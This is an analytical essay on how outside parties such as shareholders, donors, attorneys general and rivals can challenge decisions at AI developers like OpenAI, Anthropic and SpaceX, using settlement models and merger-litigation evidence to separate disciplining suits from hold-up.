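# Outside Parties' Rights to Challenge AI Developers, and Their Effect on Governance

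## Who runs AI developers, and who outside can challenge them

AI developers are companies that train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Corporate law treats them much like other companies. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which has the final say over the business, and executives run it day to day. Three of the leading developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and the rocket company SpaceX, which since February 2026 has owned xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. At each of them, a handful of insiders control the deciding votes. Insiders are the founders, executives, directors and controlling holders who run the company.

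Challenge rights are legal powers that let other people contest, block or reopen what a company's insiders decide. A small shareholder can sue over a contract that enriches a director. An investor may have negotiated a veto over a merger, and a state attorney general can object when a charity's assets pass into a business. These rights matter more at OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies' legal documents commit them to serve a public purpose as well as their owners, and that commitment means little if nobody outside can enforce it.

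### Who holds the votes and the board seats

Elon Musk holds about 82.4% of the votes at SpaceX and can elect the whole board, according to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus for its June listing. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public carry one. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so he would in effect vote on his own dismissal. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School, quoted in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026), calls the provision uncommon. Normally the board decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder who disagrees has to replace the board.

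At Anthropic, seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes this arrangement as of 19 November, when the shares began trading. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that the co-founders vote their special share by majority, so any four of them can direct it. The co-founders together own only about 10% of the company, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

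The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight people on the Foundation's board: seven independent directors and the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public.

The trust and the Foundation are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. Each can choose most or all of a developer's directors, so no one has more formal power over the developer. But both exist to be mission guardians, bodies that hold power over a company to protect its purpose and have no financial stake in its profits. The Foundation fits that description only loosely, since its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

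### Why anyone wants an outside check

Insiders make decisions in which their own interests can conflict with the company's. Pay is the clearest example. A Delaware court struck down Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, which he also runs, and the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated it in late 2025, so even the judges disagreed about whether outsiders had a valid complaint. Deals between companies with the same controller raise a similar concern. SpaceX describes its purchase of xAI as a transaction between entities under common control, meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. Common control does not make the price unfair, but it gives minority shareholders of either company a reason to ask how the price was set.

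Insiders can also use their position to make themselves harder to remove or sue. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) argued against this in a letter to SpaceX, saying that votes should be proportional to holdings because a single class of voting stock keeps the board accountable to all shareholders.

Speed is the third temptation and the one most particular to AI. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), nearly 670 of about 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Five days after the dismissal Altman was chief executive again, and only one of the old directors sat on the new three-person board. People close to the events gave different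 reasons for the break. One source cited in the paper attributed it to a split between colleagues who favoured commercial products and those who favoured the nonprofit mission.

In *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professors Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur take the episode as proof that the nonprofit's control was illusory. Weiss's more general explanation, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, is that whoever supplies a startup's money, computing power or key knowledge has leverage that doesn't appear in any charter, and that even a director who cares only about the public may yield if the company would otherwise collapse.

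That is a good argument that formal power is not enough, but a weaker one that the outsiders were right. The employees' letter accused the board of incompetence, and Weiss himself distinguishes bad decisions caused by a conflict of interest from those caused by misjudgment. Outside directors have fewer conflicts than founders, but they also know less about the product, so an outside check can stop a good decision as well as a bad one.

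Outsiders also have differing interests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic defends its founders' control as a way to protect its mission from investor pressure, and warns buyers of its shares that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. If a shareholder sued such a company for releasing a model late and won, everyone else might be worse off. Whether a right to challenge improves governance depends partly on whose interests its holder pursues, which critics of founder control tend to overlook.

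Until recently, few people tested these arrangements in court. Weiss notes that shareholders of venture-backed startups rarely sue directors, because an investor known for suing founders finds it harder to get into the next deal. Investors who buy shares on a stock exchange don't have this concern. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026, so this deterrent is now much weaker at two of the three developers.

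### Suits, court orders and the public benefit corporation

Anyone who wants to sue needs standing, the legal entitlement of a particular person to bring a particular claim. If a company overpays its chief executive, a shareholder may have standing to sue, but a customer does not. Companies can narrow standing further. SpaceX's bylaws set an ownership threshold that requires a shareholder to hold at least 3% of all shares before bringing certain suits.

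What a suit can achieve depends on who suffered the harm. If a company refuses to count a shareholder's vote, she is the one wronged, so she brings a direct suit and any damages go to her. When many people have suffered the same wrong, one or a few of them can sue on behalf of all in a class suit. Authors brought a class suit against Anthropic for using their books without permission to train Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay them $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, according to Caproasia, a financial news site.

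Directors sometimes harm their own company. If they buy a warehouse from the chairman's brother at twice its value, the company loses money, but the people who would decide whether to sue are the ones who signed the contract. A derivative suit lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. Any money recovered goes to the company, as Fortune (2026) explains in its account of SpaceX's rules. The shareholder benefits only through the value of her shares, so if she owns 0.01% of the company, a $100 million recovery gains her about $10,000. People with small stakes therefore have little financial reason to bring even strong derivative suits, which matters for any proposal to let more of them bring such suits.

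Most suits end in a settlement, an agreement that closes the case without a judgment on who was right. The authors' suit ended this way, for $1.5 billion. In class and derivative suits, a judge normally has to approve the terms because they bind people who did not negotiate them. Someone who sues only for herself can settle privately on whatever terms she accepts.

A court can also issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. For instance, a judge might forbid a company to close a merger until it tells shareholders that the buyer will pay the chief executive a bonus. Damages come after the event, often years later, but an injunction takes effect while the decision is still pending, so even a request for one can worry a company in a hurry. A company's delay cost is what it loses while a challenged decision cannot go ahead. For AI developers this can be very large.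 Anthropic raised $107.3 billion around its listing, The Tech Portal reports, when it had $69.8 billion of purchases and leases falling due within twelve months.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, or PBCs, while SpaceX is an ordinary Texas company. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit that the company has named as its purpose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes this requirement from Anthropic's prospectus. If a PBC's board held back a finished model for three months of safety tests and gave up a quarter's sales, the directors could defend that choice on public grounds alone.

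The duty to balance three interests may add little. Weiss argues that directors of ordinary corporations already have wide discretion to spend on safety, as long as they can plausibly say the spending will be profitable in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them. The duty also doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so directors who consider all three and then choose the profitable course have arguably met it. This leaves outsiders with little basis for proving a breach.

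### Three kinds of challenge right

Some rights let outsiders find out what insiders did. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to publish a prospectus, so anyone can look up Musk's share of the votes to a decimal place. Shareholders can also ask, within limits, to inspect a company's internal records.

A second group consists of rights to sue, which belong to donors and others as well as shareholders. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and later sued it, alleging that he had attached conditions to the money and that OpenAI broke them when it moved towards a for-profit structure. This is a charitable trust claim, meaning he alleges that assets given for a charitable purpose were used for something else.

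Another kind of right is the consent right, a contractual or charter right to veto a specified decision. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital investors commonly negotiate board seats and vetoes over major corporate actions. Unlike a plaintiff, who has to persuade a judge that somebody broke a duty, the holder of a veto can refuse without giving a reason.

Money alone does not give an investor control of an AI developer. Amazon and Google each own a part of Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and neither can outvote the co-founders. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, can halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, the campaign that fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan. State attorneys general have nearly a veto when a charity restructures. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she would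 not object to OpenAI's reorganisation, on the understanding that the nonprofit would keep control.

| Who | Right to information | Right to sue | Right to withhold consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority shareholders | Public filings; inspection of records, within limits | Direct, class and derivative suits, subject to any ownership threshold | A vote, but too few votes to block the insiders |
| Investors with negotiated terms | Board seats; reports that the contract promises | Suit for breach of contract | Veto over decisions that the contract or charter names |
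| Donors | The charity's public filings | Charitable trust claim, if the gift carried conditions | None |
| Mission guardians | Through the directors they choose | Rarely their main tool | Choice of directors; at OpenAI, also a halt on model releases |
| State attorneys general | Power to demand a charity's records | Suit to protect charitable assets | In effect, by objecting to a charity's restructuring |
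| Rivals and users | Documents that a court orders the developer to hand over | Competition, copyright and consumer suits | None |

### Two small shareholders

Suppose an AI developer's chief executive also owns a data centre business. The developer is about to rent space from that business for ten years at $300 million a year, when others would charge $200 million. A shareholder with a 0.1% stake asks to see the board's records and learns that no director sought a second quote. She brings a derivative suit and asks for an injunction. The board drops the contract, invites bids and saves $100 million a year. Next time, the directors collect quotes first because they know somebody may read the minutes. This effect is called discipline, meaning that insiders behave better because a breach would leave them worse off than compliance.

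A year later the same developer is about to sell $20 billion of new shares. A man who also owns 0.1% files a direct suit, complaining that his notice of the sale arrived a day late, and asks a judge to stop the sale. His claim is worth perhaps $50,000 if he wins, and the company's lawyers give him one chance in twenty. But a halt would cost the company $40 million, so its expected loss is $2 million. The company pays him $1 million to drop the suit, and nobody there behaves any differently afterwards. The man has engaged in hold-up, which means using the power to delay a decision to obtain a concession that the merits of the complaint would not have earned.

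Both holders owned the same stake and asked a court for the same kind of order. A minimum stake for derivative suits, like SpaceX's, would have stopped the woman from suing but would not, by itself, have stopped the man. For each right that outsiders hold over OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the question is whether it more often helps people like her or people like him, and whether a different design could allow suits like hers without allowing suits like his.

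## When a right to challenge disciplines insiders and when it buys a concession

The man who complained about his late notice collected $1 million on a claim worth about $2,500. Economists use a simple model of such bargains to explain why a challenger with the power to delay a company can make a lot of money without making insiders any more honest.

### How two sides arrive at a settlement

Shavell, in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (2003), begins with the worst settlement each side would accept. Suppose a shareholder has a probability p of winning an award J, and a trial would cost her c_p and the company c_d. She can expect to gain pJ − c_p from a trial, so she will refuse any smaller offer. The company can expect to lose pJ + c_d, so it will refuse any larger demand. Any settlement between these two amounts leaves both sides better off than a trial.

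Where they end up in that range depends on how well each side bargains. Equally skilled bargainers are commonly assumed to split the gain from a deal equally, an assumption that *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (Lemley and Shapiro, 2007) traces to the mathematician John Nash. The shareholder then gets the midpoint of the range, which is pJ if a trial would cost both sides the same.

Now suppose that the company cannot carry out a decision until the suit ends, and that the wait costs it D. Refusing to settle would cost the company pJ + c_d + D, and the midpoint becomes:

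Settlement = pJ + (c_d + D − c_p)/2

Only the term pJ in the formula depends on the merits of the claim, so the shareholder collects half the delay cost however weak her claim is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a shareholder who wins at trial is awarded $100 million and that a trial costs each side $4 million. If the insiders broke their duty, she has a 60% chance of winning. If they kept it, she can still sue, and she has a 5% chance because judges make mistakes. Without any delay, the company settles the strong claim for $60 million and the weak one for $5 million, so breaking the duty costs $55 million more than keeping it. Insiders who could make $40 million from a breach will refrain, but those who could make $100 million will go ahead.

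If every suit causes a delay that costs $200 million, both settlements rise by $100 million, to $160 million and $105 million. The gap between them is still $55 million, so the delay adds no deterrence and insiders who could make $100 million still go ahead. Companies whose insiders did nothing wrong each pay an extra $100 million to settle.

The result changes if a judge allows delay only when the claim is strong. A strong claim then settles for $160 million and a weak one for $5 million. The $155 million gap exceeds the $100 million gained from the breach, so the breach is no longer profitable.

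No judge sorts claims that well. Suppose a judge halts 80% of the decisions that broke a duty and 20% of those that did not. The strong claim then settles for $140 million and the weak one for $25 million, a gap of $115 million. The deterrence comes from the difference between the two rates, so a judge who halted both kinds of decision at the same rate would add none, however low that rate was.

A court could also wait to stop anything until the shareholder has won at trial. She would then have a $100 million award and an order that would cost the company another $200 million. The company would pay her half that cost, or $100 million, to lift the order. Winning is therefore worth $200 million to her, so the case would settle for $120 million if she had a 60% chance of winning and $10 million if she had a 5% chance. She still gains from her power to delay, but only in proportion to her chance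 of winning.

| When the company has to wait | Strong claim settles at | Weak claim settles at | Extra cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $60m | $5m | $55m |
| Whenever someone sues | $160m | $105m | $55m |
| Only when the claim is strong | $160m | $5m | $155m |
| In 80% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones | $140m | $25m | $115m |
| Only after the shareholder wins at trial | $120m | $10m | $110m |

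The settlements above $100 million, including the one for $160 million, depend on the shareholder wanting the court to stop the decision itself, because the company can then satisfy her claim only by giving up its plan. If she sued for money alone, the company would never settle for more than $100 million, since it could end the suit by paying the full claim. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) includes this ceiling. In such a suit, if delay were expensive enough, strong and weak claims would both settle at $100 million, and the gap between them would disappear.

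The table also assumes that people sue over proper decisions as readily as over improper ones. If they sued only over improper ones, a breach would cost $160 million and compliance would cost nothing, so the threat of delay would be an excellent deterrent. The history of merger suits is the best evidence on how selectively people sue.

### Telling discipline from hold-up

The model suggests testing any challenge right by comparing what it costs insiders who broke their duty with what it costs insiders who kept it. The difference measures discipline. Anything compliant insiders pay beyond the value of the claim on its merits is hold-up. One right can produce both. With the judge who halts 80% of bad decisions and 20% of good ones, the extra cost of a breach rises from $55 million to $115 million, and a compliant company overpays by $20 million. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often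 insiders would otherwise break their duties, which we can't learn from the model.

Applying the test requires estimating what the claim was worth, and the two sides will rarely agree on that. Economists have long argued about this question in the case of patents. In one of Lemley and Shapiro's examples, a company earns $10 on each unit of a product, and another party's patent covers a feature that adds $1 of value. If the patent were certain to stand up in court, the two would split the dollar evenly. If it has only a 40% chance of standing up, the fair royalty is 20 cents.

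But if the patent holder wins an injunction, the company has to take the product off the market while it redesigns it. Suppose the company loses a tenth of its sales over the patent's life, and the redesign costs 20% of the feature's value. The negotiated royalty is then 42 cents, more than double the benchmark, because the company could lose its profit on the whole product, not just the value of the feature. Something similar happens when a complaint about one clause in a financing agreement stops the entire financing.

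Weak claims benefit especially from such threats. Shapiro (2010), in *Injunctions, Hold-Up, and Patent Royalties*, finds that hold-up makes up the largest part of the royalty when the patent is weak, the feature is minor and the product has a high margin. One reason is that a cautious company may redesign its product before the court rules, and so pay for the redesign even if the patent turns out to be worthless. Negotiating with the patent holder before designing the product doesn't help much either. Designing around a patent that has an even chance of being upheld means treating it as certain to be upheld, so a company will pay up to twice the fair royalty rather than do that. Similarly, a board may abandon a lawful deal because one shareholder has threatened to sue.

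Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP funded the 2007 study, and all of them sell the kind of complex product it describes. In his reply, *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement*, Sidak points out that critics of hold-up call a royalty excessive from the infringer's perspective. The same caution seems to apply to corporate disputes, because nobody observes p and a company that dismisses a suit as hold-up has an interest in believing p was low.

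The test also has to consider who pays, because a payment by the company may not discipline the insider responsible. Suppose a chief executive who owns 10% of the company personally makes $100 million from a breach. If the company pays the settlement, he bears only a tenth of the cost, so the $55 million gap costs him $5.5 million. Even the $155 million gap costs him only $15.5 million, so he still profits from the breach. A derivative suit can make the person responsible bear the cost, unless the company or an insurer reimburses him.

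Compliant companies can change their plans to avoid the charge. A company might have a project that needs $1 billion up front and should earn a profit of $80 million. If it expects someone to hold up the launch and collect $105 million, it won't start, and nobody will see the lost project.

Delay also affects which disputes reach a judge. Shavell shows that two sides go to trial only when the plaintiff's estimate of the likely award exceeds the defendant's by more than their combined trial costs. In his example, a plaintiff who thinks she has a 70% chance of winning $100,000 and would spend $20,000 on a trial will accept as little as $50,000. A defendant who puts her chances at 50% and would spend $25,000 will pay up to $75,000, so they can settle. If the defendant instead puts her chances at 20%, he will pay at most $45,000, and they go to trial.

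In the $100 million dispute, a trial would cost the two sides a combined $8 million, so a disagreement of more than eight percentage points about the odds is enough to cause one. A $200 million delay raises the combined cost to $208 million, more than twice the award, and no disagreement about the odds can outweigh that. There is then always a settlement that both sides prefer to a trial, although, as Shavell notes, they may bargain badly and miss it. If they settle, no judge rules on whether the insiders broke their duty, and other companies' directors learn nothing about what that duty forbids.

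### Suits that nobody intends to take to trial

A shareholder with a 5% chance of winning $100 million has an expected gain of $5 million. If a trial would cost her $4 million, her threat to go to trial is just about believable. With a 2% chance, her expected gain falls to $2 million, so the threat shouldn't be believable. Economists call this a negative-expected-value suit. A company that knew the odds might be expected to refuse and wait for her to give up.

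Rosenberg and Shavell explain why filing a claim that isn't worth taking to trial may still pay. In their example, filing costs the plaintiff $25 and a trial would cost him another $100. He has a 1% chance of winning $1,000, so his expected award is $10 and he would never go to trial. But the defendant must spend $200 on a defence or lose the full $1,000 by default. The plaintiff demands $180. He would drop the case if the defendant fought, but the defendant would already have spent $200, so it is cheaper to settle. The plaintiff can get any sum up to the cost of the defence, even though both sides know his claim is almost worthless.

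*Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk, 1987) accepts that some or many suits brought only to get a settlement may be explained by the defendant having to spend money before the plaintiff does. It doubts that this explains all of them, since in many cases the defendant has to spend very little before the plaintiff starts spending too. That objection is weaker if a suit causes delay from the day it is filed. If a company is about to sell shares, for example, buyers may hesitate at once, before either side's lawyers have done much work.

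Bebchuk's own explanation is that defendants can't tell who is bluffing, because a plaintiff may know things they don't, such as how much harm he suffered or what a trial would cost him. Suppose a company faces many similar suits, some from people with a 60% chance at $100 million and some from bluffers who will quit if it refuses to pay. Offering everyone $56 million, the least that a genuine claimant would accept, avoids every trial. Refusing everyone costs $64 million for each genuine claimant and nothing for each bluffer. The company will therefore make the offer if fewer than one in eight is bluffing. If each trial also caused a delay that cost the company $200 million, refusing a genuine claimant would cost $264 million, and the company would do better to make the offer even if nearly four in five were bluffing.

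In this model, bluffers hurt honest claimants. When a company expects more bluffers, it offers less to everyone, so more people with good claims have to go to trial to be paid.

Bebchuk's later paper, *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (1996), relies on the fact that litigation costs come in stages. Suppose a shareholder's expected award is $3 million and a trial would cost each side $4 million, in two instalments of $2 million. The suit as a whole would lose her $1 million. But once she has paid the first instalment, going on costs $2 million and brings in $3 million, so she would go on. The company would then settle for $3 million, midway between the $1 million she would net by continuing and the $5 million the company would lose. She is therefore willing to pay the first instalment, and the company, knowing this, settles at the start. The argument is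 fragile, because if the company could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would offer $1 million after the first instalment, and she would never pay $2 million to reach that point.

*Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) reviews six explanations in all. Besides hidden information, staged costs and a defendant's early expenses, it lists a plaintiff's reputation for carrying out threats, a fee arrangement with a lawyer that makes it cheap to continue, and the chance that new information will improve the case. The chance of new information matters wherever a suit gives the plaintiff access to a company's files. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the documents contain an email that would raise the odds of winning to 60%, and that otherwise the claim is hopeless. The plaintiff's overall chance of winning is 3%, and she would lose $1 million on average if she took every such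 case to trial. If reviewing the documents costs only $1 million of the $4 million, she can review them, drop the case when there is no email, and gain about $1.9 million on average. Most of the time this will look like a nuisance suit, but it is also how outsiders find real breaches.

Rasmusen (1998) notes that a company with salaried in-house counsel can believably threaten to go to trial because doing so costs it little extra, provided the lawyers have no more valuable work to do. A large rival is more likely to be in this position than a small shareholder.

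People may also be more stubborn than the theory assumes. In *Litigation with negative expected value suits*, Deck, Pecorino and Solomon (2022) had laboratory participants play plaintiffs and defendants. Plaintiffs dropped only about three-quarters of the suits that would lose them money at trial, so a defendant who always refused to settle such suits would sometimes have ended up at trial. It is unclear how far these laboratory results apply to lawyers and boards.

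### What keeps such suits in check

A defendant who expects many suits can refuse to settle the early ones to discourage later ones, which Rosenberg and Shavell call acquiring a reputation for toughness. When delay costs are large, the company can recover the expense quickly. Refusing to settle a weak claim for $105 million costs the company $209 million if the plaintiff goes to trial: a $5 million expected award, $4 million in costs and $200 million of delay. That is $104 million more than settling, and the company recovers all of it if the refusal discourages just one similar suit later. This strategy requires the company to expect a later suit. An AI developer that raises money every few months can refuse to settle a suit over one financing to discourage suits over the next, but it goes public only once, so it has less reason to refuse to settle a suit over its public offering.

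A defendant facing repeated suits can also reuse its work. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine a company facing 1,000 nuisance suits that share the same facts. Preparing those facts costs $20,000 once, and each case costs another $50, so the defence averages $70 per case and no plaintiff can extract more than that. Repetition doesn't reduce the leverage from delay in the same way. If ten people can each stop a share sale, paying nine of them leaves the tenth able to stop it.

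Another possible check is to make losers pay the winner's legal costs, as English courts generally do. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model this ends nuisance suits, because a defendant who fights gets the cost of the defence back. If both sides would spend the same on a trial, it also makes suing more attractive to plaintiffs with a better than even chance of winning. But a rule that returned $4 million of legal fees would do little for a company that had lost $200 million waiting.

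Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants declare in advance that courts won't enforce any settlement. A bluffer would then have no reason to file. Sichelman answered in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits* that the rule would stop honest claimants too. In an earlier example of Rosenberg and Shavell's, a plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning $300 but would have to spend $250 on a trial. He is probably in the right, but his expected winnings are only $210, so he gets something only if the defendant would rather settle than pay for a defence.

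### Who pays for a small shareholder's suit

A shareholder with 0.01% of a company would gain $10,000 from a $100 million derivative recovery. With a 60% chance of winning, she can expect $6,000, but a trial costs $4 million. She would need almost 7% of the company to break even. Even a shareholder with the 3% that SpaceX requires for certain suits could expect only $1.8 million.

The lawyer's fee, rather than the shareholder's own recovery, usually drives derivative suits by small shareholders. If a court awards the lawyers 20% of a $60 million settlement, they earn $12 million for $4 million of work, however little their client owns. Weiss and White (2004) write that Delaware's courts have largely privatized the enforcement of directors' duties in public companies, meaning that they rely on private suits for work a regulator might otherwise do. Fees make this possible, but they can also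 corrupt it, since a lawyer may settle for a quick fee and a token change at the company, leaving shareholders with almost nothing.

Rivals have a stronger motive to go to trial than ordinary holders. Suppose a competitor gains $50 million from each delay. It would spend $4 million on a trial to get that gain even with no chance of winning, so its threat to go to trial is always believable. It will also want more money to settle, because settling means giving up the $50 million. A 5% claim that an ordinary holder would settle for $105 million would cost the company $130 million to settle with the rival.

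A large stake has the opposite effect. Someone who owns 10% of the company bears $20 million of a $200 million delay, far more than a 5% claim is worth, so she has reason not to bring it. Someone who owns 0.1% loses only $200,000, and a shareholder who has also bet on the share price falling may profit from the delay.

Other challengers care about the company's purpose and would sue without any prospect of payment. They can be valuable in a derivative suit, where other small shareholders have no reason to act, but they may also pursue a purpose that most shareholders don't share.

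### When rights are too weak

When nobody can afford to sue a company, outsiders can't use the threat of a lawsuit to extract concessions from it, but the threat doesn't discipline the company either. In an example from Shavell, each accident victim loses $1,000 and would have to spend $3,000 to sue, so none do. People who might cause accidents could cut the risk from 10% to 1% by spending $10, but they have no reason to, so each causes an average of $100 in harm. If victims did sue, the average cost to society would fall to $70, including both sides' legal bills, because there would be far fewer accidents.

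Corporate insiders can exploit the same gap. A chief executive who overpays a supplier he owns by $2 million a year is safe from a lawsuit if proving it costs $4 million. Suing him would be worthwhile for shareholders as a group, because it would deter other executives, but no single shareholder gains enough to do it. Insiders are safer still when their breaches are hidden, because shareholders can't assess a claim they don't know about.

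Shavell had set out the general problem in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (1982). A person deciding whether to sue ignores both the costs that the suit imposes on others, which encourages too many suits, and the benefit of deterring other people, which encourages too few. In American accident cases, plaintiffs bear about half of both sides' legal costs. In the $200 million example, the shareholder bears $4 million of the $208 million that her suit costs the two sides, or about 2%. Bearing such a small share makes excessive suits more likely where delay is expensive. Suits are probably still too rare over quiet breaches, such as the supplier's contract, where there is no pending decision to delay.

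Making suits harder in general would therefore reduce hold-up over share sales and mergers, but it would also protect insiders who profit quietly from contracts. Shavell thinks no simple rule can set the right number of suits, because a government would need to know how much each type of suit deters and what precautions cost. He considers adjusting whole categories of suit more realistic than expecting judges to weigh deterrence case by case. Separate rules for suits that can halt a decision and suits that only seek money afterwards would fit that advice.

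### What the model leaves out

Many settlements include terms other than money, such as adding an independent director, publishing a contract or having outsiders review deals with the founder's other businesses. Such terms can cost the company little and be worth a great deal to shareholders, and they discipline insiders directly when they would have prevented the breach. But a challenger can also use a settlement to extract a favour. A rival might drop its suit in return for cheap access to computing power, and an investor might do so for a better price in the next financing. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the concession benefits everyone the duty protects or just the challenger.

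The formula treats the costs of publicity and discovery, the process by which each side must hand over relevant documents, as the same for everyone, but they probably differ. If a board asked for competing bids and wrote down its reasons, handing over the minutes takes some lawyers' time. If it knowingly overpaid the founder, directors may lose their jobs over the same minutes. Discovery therefore hurts a company that breached its duties more than one that complied, even when the company settles before trial. Trade secrets are an exception, because an AI developer will pay to keep its training methods from a rival whether or not it did anything wrong.

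The model also counts delay only as a loss to the company. If a developer is about to release an AI system that its safety staff haven't finished testing, a delay that costs it $200 million might benefit everyone else. But others get that benefit only if the challenger refuses the money. A shareholder with a weak claim who collects $105 million and drops the suit lets the release go ahead before testing is finished.

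Some challengers refuse to settle. A group that values a halt at $250 million and has a 60% claim would want at least $306 million to settle, but the company would pay at most $264 million, so they go to court. A group that won't settle at any price also goes to court. Whether that helps depends on how easily the group can get its halt. If it has to prove a breach first, its refusal to settle is an advantage, because insiders can't buy it off. If filing is enough, it can hold up a lawful decision for as long as the case lasts, and the company can't make an offer that would end the case sooner.

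## What earlier litigation shows about discipline and delay

Too few people have sued AI developers for researchers to measure how selectively outsiders use their challenge rights or how long they can delay a decision. Researchers can study older litigation instead, since American shareholders have challenged well over a thousand mergers and Californians have sued over new buildings for decades.

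### Suits over almost every merger

When a listed company agrees to a takeover, its shareholders usually vote on the sale. Any of them can sue the directors for accepting too low a price or for omitting something important from the document that explains the deal. Cain, Fisch and colleagues (2018), in *The Shifting Tides of Merger Litigation*, studied 2,101 takeovers worth at least $100 million each, completed between 2003 and October 2017, and searched the filings by hand for class suits. Shareholders challenged a third of the deals in court in 2004 and 96% in 2013, when the average merger drew more than seven suits.

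Directors' conduct can't plausibly have become three times worse in nine years. When shareholders sue over nearly everything, a lawsuit isn't evidence of a breach, so any disciplinary effect on directors has to come from what happens after the suit is filed.

Merger suits usually ended in a disclosure-only settlement. The company added some facts to its disclosure document and agreed not to oppose a fee for the shareholders' lawyers. In return, it got a release that barred all its shareholders from suing over the merger again. Among takeovers completed in 2012, 85% of settlements were of this type, and the lawyers' median fee was $450,000.

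In *Confronting the Peppercorn Settlement in Merger Litigation*, Fisch, Griffith and Solomon tested whether shareholders benefit from settlements in which directors publish facts they had left out about a merger. They reasoned that these facts should generally be unfavourable to the deal, so if the facts mattered, fewer shareholders would vote for it. Across 453 large mergers from 2005 to 2012, they found no significant effect on the vote. In *Fixing Merger Litigation* (2014), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they add that nobody contests these settlements in court because companies are happy to pay the lawyers and proceed with the deal.

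Votes are an imperfect test because shareholders who can sell for well above the market price may vote yes whatever they learn. Votes also can't show whether the expectation of a suit leads companies to write fuller documents or agree to fairer terms. Some evidence hints that it does. Some settlements change the merger agreement itself, for instance by reducing the fee that the company would owe its buyer for accepting a better offer. These fell from 24% of settlements for deals completed in 2013 to 2% in 2016. Merger lawyers told Cain and colleagues that they had stopped writing the extreme terms that used to justify such changes. If so, earlier suits had disciplined later deals in a way that counting settlements would not show. But the lawyers were describing their own work, and Cain and colleagues had no way to check.

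The fees look too small to be payments for delay. In the settlement model, a company that would have to wait for the suit to end settles for half of what the delay would cost it, which on a large merger should be far more than $450,000. But judges rarely made companies wait. In 2012 a Delaware judge refused to stop the sale of Delphi Financial because the buyer was paying a large premium, even though the shareholders would probably have proved some of their claims. The typical fee therefore looks more like a payment to avoid the cost of a legal defence, as in Rosenberg and Shavell's account of nuisance suits.

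A few of these suits were serious. Shareholders of the fruit company Dole won a $148 million judgment for disloyalty in 2015, and a suit over the games company Activision Blizzard settled for $275 million.

### Trulia and the move to federal court

In January 2016 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about the many companies incorporated there, refused to approve a disclosure-only settlement over the sale of Trulia, a property website. Chancellor Andre Bouchard wrote that the court would keep rejecting such settlements unless the new facts corrected a plainly material error or omission and the release was narrow. A few months earlier, in *Corwin*, the Delaware Supreme Court also made damages harder to win once a fully informed majority of disinterested shareholders had approved a merger.

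| Year of completion | Deals that drew a suit | Sued deals with a suit in Delaware | Sued deals with a suit in federal court | Cases that ended with a mootness fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 33% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| 2010 | 90% | 49% | 26% | 0% |
| 2013 | 96% | 52% | 32% | 0% |
| 2015 | 89% | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| 2016 | 73% | 34% | 39% | 22% |
| 2017 (to October) | 85% | 9% | 87% | 75% |

The table shows Cain and colleagues' counts. The shares overlap because some deals drew suits in several courts. Filings dipped in 2016 and then recovered, but by 2017 lawyers had almost stopped filing in Delaware. Many companies have bylaws that require shareholders to bring state-law claims there, but those bylaws can't stop shareholders from claiming in other courts that the merger document broke federal disclosure law.

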